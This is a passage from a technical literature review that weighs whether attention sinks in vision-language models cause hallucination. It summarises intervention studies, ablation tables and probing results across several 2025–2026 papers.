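Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, make the stronger claim that sinks "hijack" attention and so contribute to hallucination. Part of their evidence comes from MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions on 14 tasks, including counting objects, reading text and simple reasoning. They scaled each attention weight by a gradient to estimate how much that weight contributed to the response, then compared hallucinated responses with faithful ones. The ten most-attended tokens held 35.8% of the attention in hallucinated responses and 20.1% in faithful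 ones. The single most-attended token held 4.3% in hallucinated responses and 2.4% in faithful ones.

This correlation could arise in several ways without sinks causing errors. The ten most-attended tokens are not always sinks. If a question is about a small object that covers only a few patches, a model that attends to the right place will also have highly concentrated attention. Small objects are harder to recognise, so such questions would produce both more concentration and more errors.

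They then removed the most-attended tokens from the attention distribution and scaled up the rest. In one head of LLaVA-1.5, the top ten tokens all showed background, and removing them left a man's head as the most prominent region. Removing twelve deleted the man's head too, because the 11th and 12th tokens were part of it. MME scores followed the same pattern, rising steadily as the number of removed tokens went from 2 to 10 and then falling.

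The rise is better evidence for crowding out than VAR's results, because the freed attention was not deliberately directed anywhere useful. It also differs from Kang and colleagues' finding that masking visual sinks hardly matters. One possible reason is that the experiments removed different tokens, since Chen, Sheng and colleagues ranked tokens by attention and Kang and colleagues used activations. The benchmark may also explain the difference. MME tests far more than whether an object is present, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer hallucinated objects.

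Removing tokens by rank eventually removes evidence, so Chen, Sheng and colleagues designed a gentler method. At each of the middle layers, it picks the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention on the image, adds up their attention maps and takes the five highest positions. It then replaces the weight at each position with the average over the 3 × 3 block of patches around it. An isolated peak of 9% whose eight neighbours have 0.1% each drops to about 1.1%. If the neighbours have 5% each, as they might on a real object, it drops only to 5.4%. Finally, the method rescales the weights to add up to 1.

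This step is one of three components of the method, Saliency-Driven Perceptual Realignment (SDPR). The second adjusts the stored keys of image tokens so that patches related to the question receive more attention. The third, contrastive decoding, compares the model's prediction with one that relies more on language habits and, where the two differ, penalises words that those habits make more likely. SDPR raised POPE scores by up to 6.93 points. On LLaVA-1.5, its average accuracy gain was between 2.9 and 4.3 points, depending on the image collection.

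The ablation covers MME and short captions of up to 32 tokens, both on LLaVA-1.5.

| Components in use | MME score | CHAIR-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,648.0 | 10.8 |
| Sink redistribution | 1,688.0 | 10.4 |
| Key adjustment | 1,680.2 | 10.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 1,779.0 | 8.4 |
| Sink redistribution and key adjustment | 1,692.6 | 10.2 |
| Sink redistribution and contrastive decoding | 1,841.2 | 8.2 |
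| Key adjustment and contrastive decoding | 1,811.4 | 8.2 |
| All three | 1,855.9 | 7.2 |

On its own, sink redistribution provides about a fifth of the full gain on MME and a ninth of the reduction in CHAIR-S. Contrastive decoding, which does not target sinks, provides about two thirds of the reduction in CHAIR-S by itself. Adding sink redistribution to the other two components lowers CHAIR-S from 8.2% to 7.2%, so it may work better in combination. The ablation leaves out POPE, so we can't tell how much of the 6.93 points is related to sinks.

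Chen, Sheng and colleagues also compared VAR with their own method, and VAR's gains mostly disappeared. Averaged over three image collections, the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 was 76.6% without VAR and 76.5% with it. In captions of up to 64 tokens, VAR raised CHAIR-S on all three models they tested, from 21.2% to 22.2% on LLaVA-1.5, from 31.6% to 32.6% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.4% to 20.2% on InternVL2.5. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, and the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored about 8 points lower here than in Kang and colleagues' tests, so the set-ups clearly differed. Even so, these results matter because VAR's original gains were small.

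### Sinks at different depths

If sinks crowd out visual evidence, it should matter where in the model they do so. Kang and colleagues found that visual sinks appear by layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and persist through the last layer. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates encoder sinks from decoder sinks, which it traces to deep layers of the language model. But a sink can exist at a layer without dominating the attention there.

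Song and Yoo (2026), who introduced SAGE emphasis in *Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis*, asked models different questions about the same image and compared the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention. In the early and late layers, attention fell on nearly the same patches whatever the question. In the middle layers, it shifted to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso and to a wall clock when it was about the time. This observation alone does not link the fixed patches to errors.

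To intervene, Song and Yoo used a separate vision model to mark a region of interest in the image. At a chosen layer, SAGE emphasis adds 5 to the attention scores of image tokens inside the region and subtracts 2 from those outside. Because the softmax is exponential, the ratio of an inside token's attention weight to an outside token's grows by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100.

Their largest gains come from choosing the best layer separately for each benchmark, which they describe as an upper bound. They also tested a single layer on every benchmark, chosen in advance using only attention statistics. With that layer, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose only from 72.7% to 73.1% on POPE, but from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. So SAGE emphasis hardly helped with object hallucination, though it helped a lot when the answer depended on a small region.

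A control replaced the region with random image tokens. POPE accuracy fell to 72.1% and TextVQA to 43.1%, slightly below the unmodified model. The control still reduced the score of any sink outside the random region, so this is further evidence that taking attention from sinks does not help unless the right patches receive it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of sinks, because most of the relevant patches lost attention too. Song and Yoo say that nobody has tested whether explicitly suppressing sink tokens would add anything to their method.

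When Song and Yoo intervened at two layers at once, average TextVQA accuracy was 19.2% for pairs of very early layers, 62.0% for pairs of middle layers and 62.4% for pairs of final layers. The crowding-out view does not obviously predict this pattern. If the main problem were that sinks dominate attention, we would expect intervening at the final layers, where attention collapses onto fixed patches, to help clearly more than intervening at the middle ones.

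Kan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, attribute more of the problem to the late layers. They report that intermediate layers of these models often give better results than the final ones, and attribute this to "re-sinking", in which attention heads turn into sink heads that favour uninformative background. They argue that this happens because text dominates the training signal, so attention to the image receives only sparse gradients and the heads drift away from it.

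Their method keeps the heads that focus on relevant regions and makes the attention of the sink heads sparser, while one shared head preserves information about the whole scene. It improved results on 20 benchmarks, including tests of hallucination, and ran 10.3% faster. The link between re-sinking and poor predictions in the final layers is a correlation, since both could follow from how the model was trained. The change to the sink heads is an intervention, but it alters whole heads. If a shared head is needed to preserve information about the scene, the sink heads may have been carrying some of that information.

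### Strengthening the image without weakening the sinks

*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the sinks' loss of attention from the image's gain. Chen, Li and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts a token's hidden state at each layer into the word it most resembles. For an image token that covers part of a phone, the word is meaningless in the early layers and becomes "phone" after layer 20. Some background tokens instead produce the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", at layer after layer. Chen, Li and colleagues call these inert tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, they make up about 1% of image tokens, and over 75% of them are among the 5% that receive the most attention. Kang and colleagues' activation criterion identifies some inert tokens as visual sinks but misses 43% of them.

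When a model named an object that was not in the image, the heads that attend most to images put a larger share of their image attention on inert tokens than when the model named an object that was there. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that losing attention to real content causes hallucination. But this is another correlation, and we would expect it even if inert tokens were harmless, because a hallucinated object has no patches for a head to attend to.

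Models may acquire inert tokens early in training. In a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained only through the first stage, which links images to language, almost all the attention went to inert tokens. The later stage, which trains the model to follow instructions, apparently reduced the problem. This seems to conflict with the idea that text-dominated training steadily pushes heads towards sinks, although the two studies look at different stages and layers.

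Their method, HAVAE, ranks heads by how much attention they give to image tokens that are not inert when the model names real objects, and in most models it selects the top 450. It then increases each selected head's attention to each image token by a fraction of the average attention that all heads in the layer give to that token. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 48.2% to 18.2% and CHAIR-I from 14.2% to 3.8%, while F1 for the objects mentioned stayed about the same (76.4 and 76.7). POPE accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.2%.

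The formula adds attention to every image token, including the inert ones. HAVAE therefore doesn't specifically take attention away from visual sinks, yet it reduced hallucination far more than VAR did. Information about sinks still helped in choosing the heads. When Chen, Li and colleagues ranked heads by their total attention to the image instead, CHAIR-S fell further, to 7.8%, but F1 dropped to 65.8, a sign that the captions left out many real objects.

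They then added a penalty on attention to inert tokens, expecting a further improvement. CHAIR-S was 18.2% without the penalty and between 19.0% and 20.2% at the four strengths they tried. POPE accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.2%. A stronger penalty did not consistently make CHAIR-S worse, so the small increase could be noise, but the penalty showed no sign of helping. Masking inert tokens entirely also had a negligible effect on POPE, as in Kang and colleagues' test.

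This is the most direct evidence here against the claim that background patches crowd out visual evidence, but the penalty was only tested on top of HAVAE. HAVAE already gives the image extra attention, so there may have been no shortage for the penalty to relieve. Applying the penalty to an unmodified model would show whether inert tokens crowd out evidence when attention to the image is scarce.

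## The case that sinks are harmless by-products

On the by-product view, a penalty on inert background patches does little because those patches weren't drawing attention away from the visual evidence. For example, a head whose query matches patches that show a dog gives most of its attention to those patches if the image has them, and to a sink if it doesn't. Attention to sinks therefore rises when the visual evidence is weak, which is also when a model is more likely to hallucinate.

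For example, suppose a sink has a score of 4 and each of 100 image patches has a score of 0. The sink gets $e^4/(e^4 + 100)$, or 35%, of the attention, and each patch gets about 0.65%. If one patch instead shows a dog and scores 6, the sink's share drops to $e^4/(e^4 + 99 + e^6)$, or 10%, and the dog patch gets 72%. The sink has the same key, value and score in both cases.

If the model writes "dog" for both an image with a dog and an image without one, a study comparing the two answers will find about 3.6 times as much sink attention in the hallucinated one. But deleting the sink from the image without a dog would only raise each remaining patch's share of attention from 0.65% to 1%, and none of those patches shows a dog.

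### Why heads rest on a sink

This account comes from research on text-only language models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, by Gu, Pang and colleagues, trained small models from scratch and varied the attention mechanism. It counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. In the model with ordinary attention, 18.2% of heads met this threshold.

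One variant gave every head an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The extra key became a sink in 73.3% of heads, no head had a sink at the first token, and the model predicted text about as well as before. When the value vector was fixed at a large value instead, only 1.5% of heads had a sink at the extra key, and 25.9% had one at the first token again. The models apparently learned to put spare attention where it had the least effect.

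Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight independently of the others. In models with a billion parameters, this cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. This may explain why models still relied on the first tokens when Xiao and colleagues added 1 to the softmax denominator. The weights in those models still shared a denominator, so a high score for one token lowered the weights of the rest.

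*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little when it is not. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports the same two states in a one-layer model trained on a synthetic task.

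A by-product in this sense can still be useful to the model. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the hidden states of different tokens from blending as they pass through many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens if they also removed the first token. So a sink could be important for language processing without causing hallucination.

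### What happens when the object disappears

The by-product view predicts that removing visual evidence will raise sink attention. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in captions in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*. For 180 correct object mentions across 80 categories, they masked the object in the image and kept the caption the same. As a control, they used a mask of equal area that did not target the object.

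In one head, masking the object reduced attention to the image from 26.4% to 20.6% and raised attention to the text sink from 48.8% to 53.4%. The logarithm of the sink's weight splits into two parts:

$$\log \alpha_s = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

Here $z_s$ is the sink's score and the sum covers all visible tokens. The text sink comes before the image, so the mask cannot change its key. The sink's score barely moved, but the sum shrank because the image patches no longer matched the query. In the worked example, too, only the sum changes.

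Because this experiment changes the evidence directly, it shows that weak evidence can raise sink attention. But in another head, masking the object lowered sink attention by 12.7 percentage points and left attention to the image unchanged. Attention to the object's name, which the model was still writing, rose by 10.3 points, and attention to other recent text rose by 1.9. Yang and colleagues suggest that such heads help continue the sentence, so they attend to language cues when the visual evidence disappears. The resting-place account therefore describes only some heads, and an average over heads can hide both effects.

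They used these patterns to detect hallucinations with a simple classifier, whose inputs are the image attention and sink attention of every head and three measures of the model's confidence. Given one hallucinated and one correct mention, the classifier assigns the higher risk to the hallucinated one about 93% of the time. The rate is still 88% when both mentions are of the same category and at similar positions in the caption, so the tendency of errors to come late in a caption cannot fully explain the result.

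When the risk of hallucination is high, the decoding method returns to the start of the object's name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and generates a different continuation. At a threshold chosen to keep 90% of correct mentions, it reduced CHAIR-S by 30.4% and CHAIR-I by 37.0% without shortening the captions. The method does not change the attention weights, so sink attention can help reduce hallucination even if it is only a symptom.

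### Editing the key of a visual sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested what visual sinks do by editing keys to remove them. They studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families, mainly on V\*, a set of multiple-choice questions about small details in large images. V\* marks the relevant object with a box, and they defined a visual sink as an image token outside that box that receives at least 100 times the average attention for an image token.

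By this definition, visual sinks received a substantial share of the image attention in seven of the ten models. The language model seemed to determine whether this happened. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues found that a visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. To test whether this direction causes the attention, they removed it from the sinks' keys at one layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of image attention on these tokens fell from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. They then gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens received 91% to 97% of the image attention in the four models they edited. A token's content therefore matters little, since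 almost any patch with the right key becomes a sink.

For the main experiment, they applied a gentler edit at every layer. Let $\hat{u}$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key, and let $m$ be the median of $k_j \cdot \hat{u}$ over all image tokens. For each image token whose key aligns closely enough with the text sink's, the new key is

$$k_j' = k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m)\,\hat{u} .$$

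After the edit, the token's key has a typical component along $\hat{u}$ and no longer draws extra attention from queries. Its value vector and the rest of its key are unchanged, so the token can still pass on whatever information it carried before.

Four of the models with strong visual sinks use full attention in every layer, so each token can attend to everything before it. The table shows how the edit affected these models on V\*.

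| Model | Attention on the text sink (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 97 |

The attention is called borrowed because it returned to the text sink, which gained 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the relevant object stayed about the same. Accuracy changed by at most three points. Results were similar on HR-Bench, another set of questions about fine details.

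Part of the return to the text sink follows from the softmax, which scales up all the remaining weights in a head by the same factor, so the largest weight gains the most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share grew by about 18%. At the same rate, an object with 0.5% of the attention would gain less than 0.1 percentage points. So the sinks were not keeping a useful amount of attention from the object.

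### Why small value vectors make this possible

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that a head outputs zero if it puts all its attention on a token whose value vector is zero. In the four full-attention models, a visual sink's value vector was less than a tenth as long as that of a typical image token. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the image attention but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the head's output.

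The visual sinks' values also pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's value. Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention on the text sink and 20% on a visual sink, and both have the same value vector, of length 0.05. Together they add a vector of length 0.035 to the head's output. If the visual sink's 20% moves to the text sink, the output stays the same, which explains why the attention map can change sharply while the answer does not. If that 20% moves instead to ordinary patches whose values have length 1 and point the same way, it adds a vector of length 0.2, almost six times what the two sinks supplied together.

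The text sink contributed more, supplying 38% to 66% of the output vector's length at the same layers, because the large amount of attention it receives makes up for its small value vector. But it is the first token in these models, so it cannot carry information about the image. Su and colleagues describe evidence that the sinks' combined contribution in a head stays nearly constant from token to token, which makes it act like a fixed bias.

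That bias may not matter much in the heads that rely most on sinks. In an experiment on language models, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value to zero in heads where that token received more than 75% of the attention. Performance stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### Forcing the freed attention onto the image

The key edit does not fully test crowding out, because the freed attention went to another sink rather than to the image, where one could argue the model needed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They spread the attention on visual sinks over the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention those tokens already had.

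Attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, whether the redistribution covered all heads or only those that put more than half of their attention on the image. The redistribution disturbed the output more than the key edit did, and left 89% to 97% of the answers unchanged. We would expect the larger disturbance from the value vectors, since the attention moved from tokens that pass on almost nothing to tokens that pass on a lot.

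These results may also help explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B could not answer questions when Kang and colleagues applied Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) to every head. VAR takes attention from text sinks as well as visual ones, whereas this experiment took it only from image tokens and did no such damage. LLaVA-1.5-7B may therefore have failed because VAR reduced attention to the text sink, although the two studies used different models.

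More attention to an object helps only if its tokens contain the detail needed to answer the question. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues cropped the most-attended region from the original image and inserted it as a second image. This raised accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. All three Qwen3-VL models improved significantly on the highest-resolution images, where they had at first received only about a third of the pixels, but none did on V\*, where they had already received the full image. So some of the models' errors seem to come from missing visual detail, which reallocating attention cannot restore.

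Sinks did interfere with this method, because it uses the attention map to decide where to crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, crops based on the original map missed the relevant object in 78% of cases, compared with 10% for crops based on a map without the sinks. Sinks can therefore mislead a person or program that reads the attention map, even if they do not affect the model's own answer.

### The Gemma-4 exception

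The three Gemma-4 models have strong visual sinks that do affect the output. Most of their layers use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. When the prompt contains a large image, the question tokens in these layers are too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens then receive 63% to 81% of the attention to the image.

To test whether these tokens stand in for the missing text sink, Zhang and colleagues shrank the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fit inside the window. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image, and attention to the strongest image token fell to a third or less. Shrinking the image also removed detail, which could also have affected the result, but the result fits the resting-place account well.

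But these sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, so attention to them affects the head's output. Their contribution was 1 to 1.2 times as long as the head's whole output, which is possible because other tokens partly cancelled it. Removing it substantially changed the output's direction, whereas removing the sinks' contribution in the full-attention models barely did.

The key edit did not work properly on Gemma-4, where the strongest image tokens kept almost all their attention. Up to 22% of the answers on V\* still changed, but accuracy moved by no more than three points because some changes corrected mistakes and others introduced new ones. A stable accuracy score alone is therefore weak evidence that an edit did nothing. The evidence is stronger for the four full-attention models, because 94% to 99% of their individual answers also stayed the same.

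The edit's effect on Qwen3-VL-2B may illustrate the same danger. It lowered accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61% in this model, which has only weak visual sinks. At layer 2, the edit turned ordinary image tokens into a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times the average attention. When the researchers left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy recovered to 65%, close to the 66% from a second run without the edit. Since the edit does not change value vectors, the new sink may have kept ordinary value vectors and passed on content that the model did not need.

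An attention map doesn't show which of these cases applies. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, the type of network that many vision encoders use. In one large model, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had ordinary value vectors and added nearly the same vector to every token. Setting the value vectors of the first kind to zero made little difference, but giving those sinks ordinary value vectors or blocking attention to them disrupted the model. So a sink that passes on nothing can still be useful by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to other tokens.

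### Removing the tokens altogether

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They deleted the sink tokens before the image reached the language model, so these tokens could not attract attention or pass on information at any layer. They identified encoder sinks by their unusually large vectors in the last layer of the vision encoder, and decoder sinks by the concentration ratio of Kang and colleagues. Decoder sinks start to behave as sinks only after layer 2, but the researchers could identify them at the input because their vectors are already very similar across images.

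The model averaged 52.7 over 12 benchmarks with all its sinks, 52.7 without decoder sinks, 52.8 without encoder sinks and 52.8 without either. Its F1 score on POPE was 85.9 in all four cases. On HallusionBench, which tests for both language-driven errors and visual illusions, accuracy was 36.2% with all the sinks and 36.6% without them. Without the decoder sinks, attention moved to text sinks in the system prompt, much as it did in the key-editing experiment.

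If visual sinks carried information the model needed for these tasks, deleting them should have lowered the scores. The results are weaker evidence against crowding out, because most of the freed attention went to other sinks. But they do show that just removing visual sinks does not help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Fan and colleagues argue that even encoder sinks carry no image-specific information, because the sinks' average vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. But two vectors of equal length that are this similar can still differ by almost 14% of that length. That difference could contain information about the image, so the deletion results are better evidence than the similarity.

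They also identified a group of "dead" tokens, which look much the same in every image and receive little attention. Deleting these, about 30% of all image tokens, raised the overall average to 53.7, and nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involve locating an object. Tokens that receive little attention can therefore interfere with a task, although the deleted sinks, which received a lot, did not. Newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, did not have the same repetitive clusters, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

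Another comparison suggests that POPE may be insensitive to such deletions. When the researchers deleted the same number of tokens at random from those that were not dead, the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 48.5, but POPE fell only from 85.9 to 84.2 and HallusionBench did not change. If deleting that much of the image changes these two scores so little, an unchanged score after deleting a few sinks cannot rule out a small effect.

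### Short answers and long captions

Both studies mainly tested short answers. Zhang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about visual details, and did not run POPE or CHAIR. Fan and colleagues used POPE, HallusionBench, and tests of reading text, answering general questions and locating objects, but did not test long captions. Yet hallucinations in captions cluster towards the end, and sinks in the generated text have time to form only after the model has written many words. Neither study removed sinks of that kind.

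Zhang and colleagues kept the key edit active at every step while InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B generated reasoning traces of up to 192 tokens on 60 questions, the longest outputs they generated this way. They measured how far the edit shifted the predicted probabilities at each step using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The shift stayed at a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of this measure) and did not grow along the trace. This is some evidence that the effect of removing visual sinks does not build up over a longer text.

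Small shifts can add up over a whole caption. If each token in a 100-token caption contributed 0.003 nats, the total would be 0.3, and Pinsker's inequality would allow up to 39% of randomly sampled captions to change. The real figure could be far lower, and a changed caption is not necessarily less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also report a "caption" score without defining it. It was between 0.73 and 0.85 in the four full-attention models with strong sinks, and 0.87 in InternVL3-8B, where the edit did almost nothing. If the score measures how closely the captions match before and after the edit, most of the difference between them would have a source other than the edit, but the score would not show whether the captions contained more or fewer hallucinated objects.

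For captions, the closest test of the by-product view is still the one by Chen, Li and colleagues, who added a penalty on inert tokens to HAVAE. Their test does not cover an unmodified model.

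## The case that some sinks carry useful visual information

The deletion tests suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B can answer short questions without any of its visual sinks. Some researchers nevertheless argue that there are different kinds of sinks, and that removing the ones that summarise the whole scene can do harm. Some researchers who study audio-visual models make a similar claim about sinks that combine sound and video.

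### Spreading attention over the image in the first layers

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, propose strengthening visual sinks to reduce hallucination. They count an image token as a vision sink in a given head if the average attention it receives from later tokens exceeds a threshold, usually 0.15% or 0.2%. They call the head a dense vision sink head if at least 15% of the image tokens are sinks in that head.

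These thresholds are low. A head that spread all its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would give each token about 0.17%. Suppose one head puts 90% of its attention on a single background patch, while another spreads 90% evenly over the image. The first head has one vision sink and counts as sparse. The second gives every image token 0.156%, so all 576 count as sinks at the lower threshold. A dense head in this sense attends broadly to the image, which is almost the opposite of a head dominated by an attention sink.

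Dense heads occurred mostly in the first two layers. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 5,000 images, more heads in these layers were dense for correct tokens than for hallucinated ones. Position in the caption could explain some of this difference, because hallucinations come late, when more text competes for attention and fewer image tokens pass a fixed threshold. But a smaller test with one-token answers, where caption position plays no role, found a similar link.

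The method, Enhancing Vision Attention Sinks (EVAS), finds the head with the most vision sinks in an early layer and copies its attention map to the layer's other heads. Each head keeps its own value vectors, so the heads still pass on different information, but all from the same tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 47.0% to 36.4% and CHAIR-I from 13.8% to 9.9%. EVAS lowered CHAIR-S on all nine models tested, by 1.0 (Qwen-VL-Chat) to 13.4 points (InternVL), and raised F1 on POPE by 0.4 to 1.4 points. In the same tests, VAR, which weakens sinks, had a CHAIR-S of 52.4%, compared with 51.0% for ordinary beam search.

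An ablation varied how many of the 32 heads in layer 2 received the copied map. Recall is the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions.

| Heads with the copied map | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 78.1 |
| 8 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 47.4 | 14.0 | 77.5 |
| 28 | 42.2 | 11.9 | 74.9 |
| 32 | 36.4 | 9.9 | 73.9 |

For every 100 objects present, the captions in the first row mention about 78 real objects and 13 hallucinated ones. In the last row, they mention about 74 real objects and 8 hallucinated ones. By these rough figures, EVAS removes five hallucinated objects but also loses four real ones. In the main comparison, however, recall is 75.2% with both beam search and EVAS, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

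The last four heads account for 5.8 points of the 14.4-point drop in CHAIR-S. By then 28 heads already share the dense map, so the gain may come from removing whatever the other four were doing. Copying a randomly chosen head's map to the whole layer would help separate the effect of dense attention from that of making the heads alike.

EVAS also raised the accuracy of four text-only language models by 0.5 to 3.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and by 0.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Part of its benefit may therefore have nothing to do with visual information.

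Of the studies that favour keeping or strengthening sinks, the EVAS study measures hallucination most thoroughly. But its results fit the crowding-out view at least as well, because EVAS replaces narrow attention with broad attention to the image.

### How encoder sinks and decoder sinks differ

The claim that sinks summarise the scene mostly concerns vision-encoder sinks. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, identify these by the length of their vectors in the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most image tokens have vectors shorter than 60, while three to five per image exceed the threshold of 100. They identify decoder sinks by Kang and colleagues' concentration ratio.

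The two kinds also differ inside the language model, where decoder sinks have extreme values on the same channels as the text sink and encoder sinks have them on channels 982, 2494 and 3263. While the model generated its answers, each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average and each decoder sink 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. Luo and colleagues warn that earlier experiments that redistributed attention may have mixed the effects of the two kinds.

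The language model seems to learn to give encoder sinks their large values. In a model with 3 billion parameters, no channel stood out during the first training stage, which trained only the projector. Within 400 steps of the second stage, which also trained the language model, one channel reached a value of 44, and it stayed the largest for the rest of training.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Choi and colleagues count an average of 2.6 encoder sinks per image and about seven decoder sinks per layer from layer 2 onwards. The two types are less distinct in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model with a different encoder and language model. In that model, the tokens that later became decoder sinks already had raised values on other channels when they left the encoder.

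### What the sinks contain

Luo and colleagues tested what encoder sinks represent by passing image tokens through the language model without letting them exchange information, then converting each token into its most likely words. The encoder sinks often produced "cat" on 300 images of cats and "person" on 300 images of people. Ordinary tokens produced far fewer relevant words.

Their attention maps are weaker evidence. In a late layer of the encoder, an ordinary patch received attention mainly from its neighbours, while a sink received it from patches across the foreground or background. This shows that many patches read from the sink, but not that the sink has gathered information from them.

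A more quantitative test uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe is accurate on new images, the vectors contain information about that property. Luo and colleagues used probes to compare the average of each image's encoder sinks with the average of five random ordinary tokens. The table gives the accuracy for CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

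| Property | Chance (%) | Ordinary tokens (%) | Encoder sinks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Brightness of the scene | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 |

Encoder sinks contain a lot of information about what the main object is and almost none about where it is. This contradicts Fan and colleagues' conclusion that encoder sinks carry no image-specific information. The small differences between the sink vectors are apparently enough to identify the object.

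Choi and colleagues extended the probes to every layer of the language model and to decoder sinks. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes, and probed for four properties:

- the number of objects in the scene
- the size of the largest object, in five bands
- which of eight colours are present
- which of three shapes are present

Probes predicted all four properties more accurately from either kind of sink than from five random ordinary tokens, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for the number of objects. For colour and shape, ordinary tokens gradually caught up in the deeper layers, though the probes' accuracy on the sinks stayed level or rose with depth.

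The result for decoder sinks is surprising because these tokens acquire the same massive activations as a text sink, which contains nothing about the image. But both sets of probes compare sinks with only five ordinary tokens. Five random patches may all show empty background, and the language model can use more than 560 others. The probes therefore show that a sink holds more information about the scene than a typical patch does. They don't show whether sinks hold anything that the ordinary tokens lack as a group, which would require a probe given all the ordinary tokens.

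A probe also reads a token's whole hidden state, but much of that information may contribute little to the answer if the token's value vector is very small. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found such small value vectors for the visual sinks in four models. Choi and colleagues themselves note that the presence of information does not imply that the model uses it.

### Answering from the sinks alone

Luo and colleagues tested whether encoder sinks are useful by giving the language model only those sinks. They sorted 600 questions by image complexity and by whether each concerned the whole scene or a detail. With encoder sinks alone, the model did well on simple images, such as diagrams. For questions about details in complex images, removing the encoder sinks improved its answers.

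When LLaVA-7B received only the encoder sinks, about 0.5% of its image tokens, its accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, rose from 25.3% to 32.0% for algebra and from 20.9% to 30.1% for geometry. On MME, its score for questions about computer code rose from 42.5 to 65.0, but its scores fell from 160 to 60 for counting and from 133 to 55 for locating objects.

These gains may be weak evidence about the sinks. Each MME task has a maximum score of 200, and random guessing averages 75 (50 for individual questions and 25 for pairs answered correctly). The model therefore scored below chance on the code questions both before and after over 99% of the image was removed. The removal may have helped because the discarded patches had been misleading the model, or because the question's text was a better guide. Running the model with no image, and again with a few random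 patches, would show whether the sinks contributed anything.

The losses are easier to interpret. Counting accuracy fell from well above chance to slightly below it, even though the probes could partly recover the number of objects from the same sinks.

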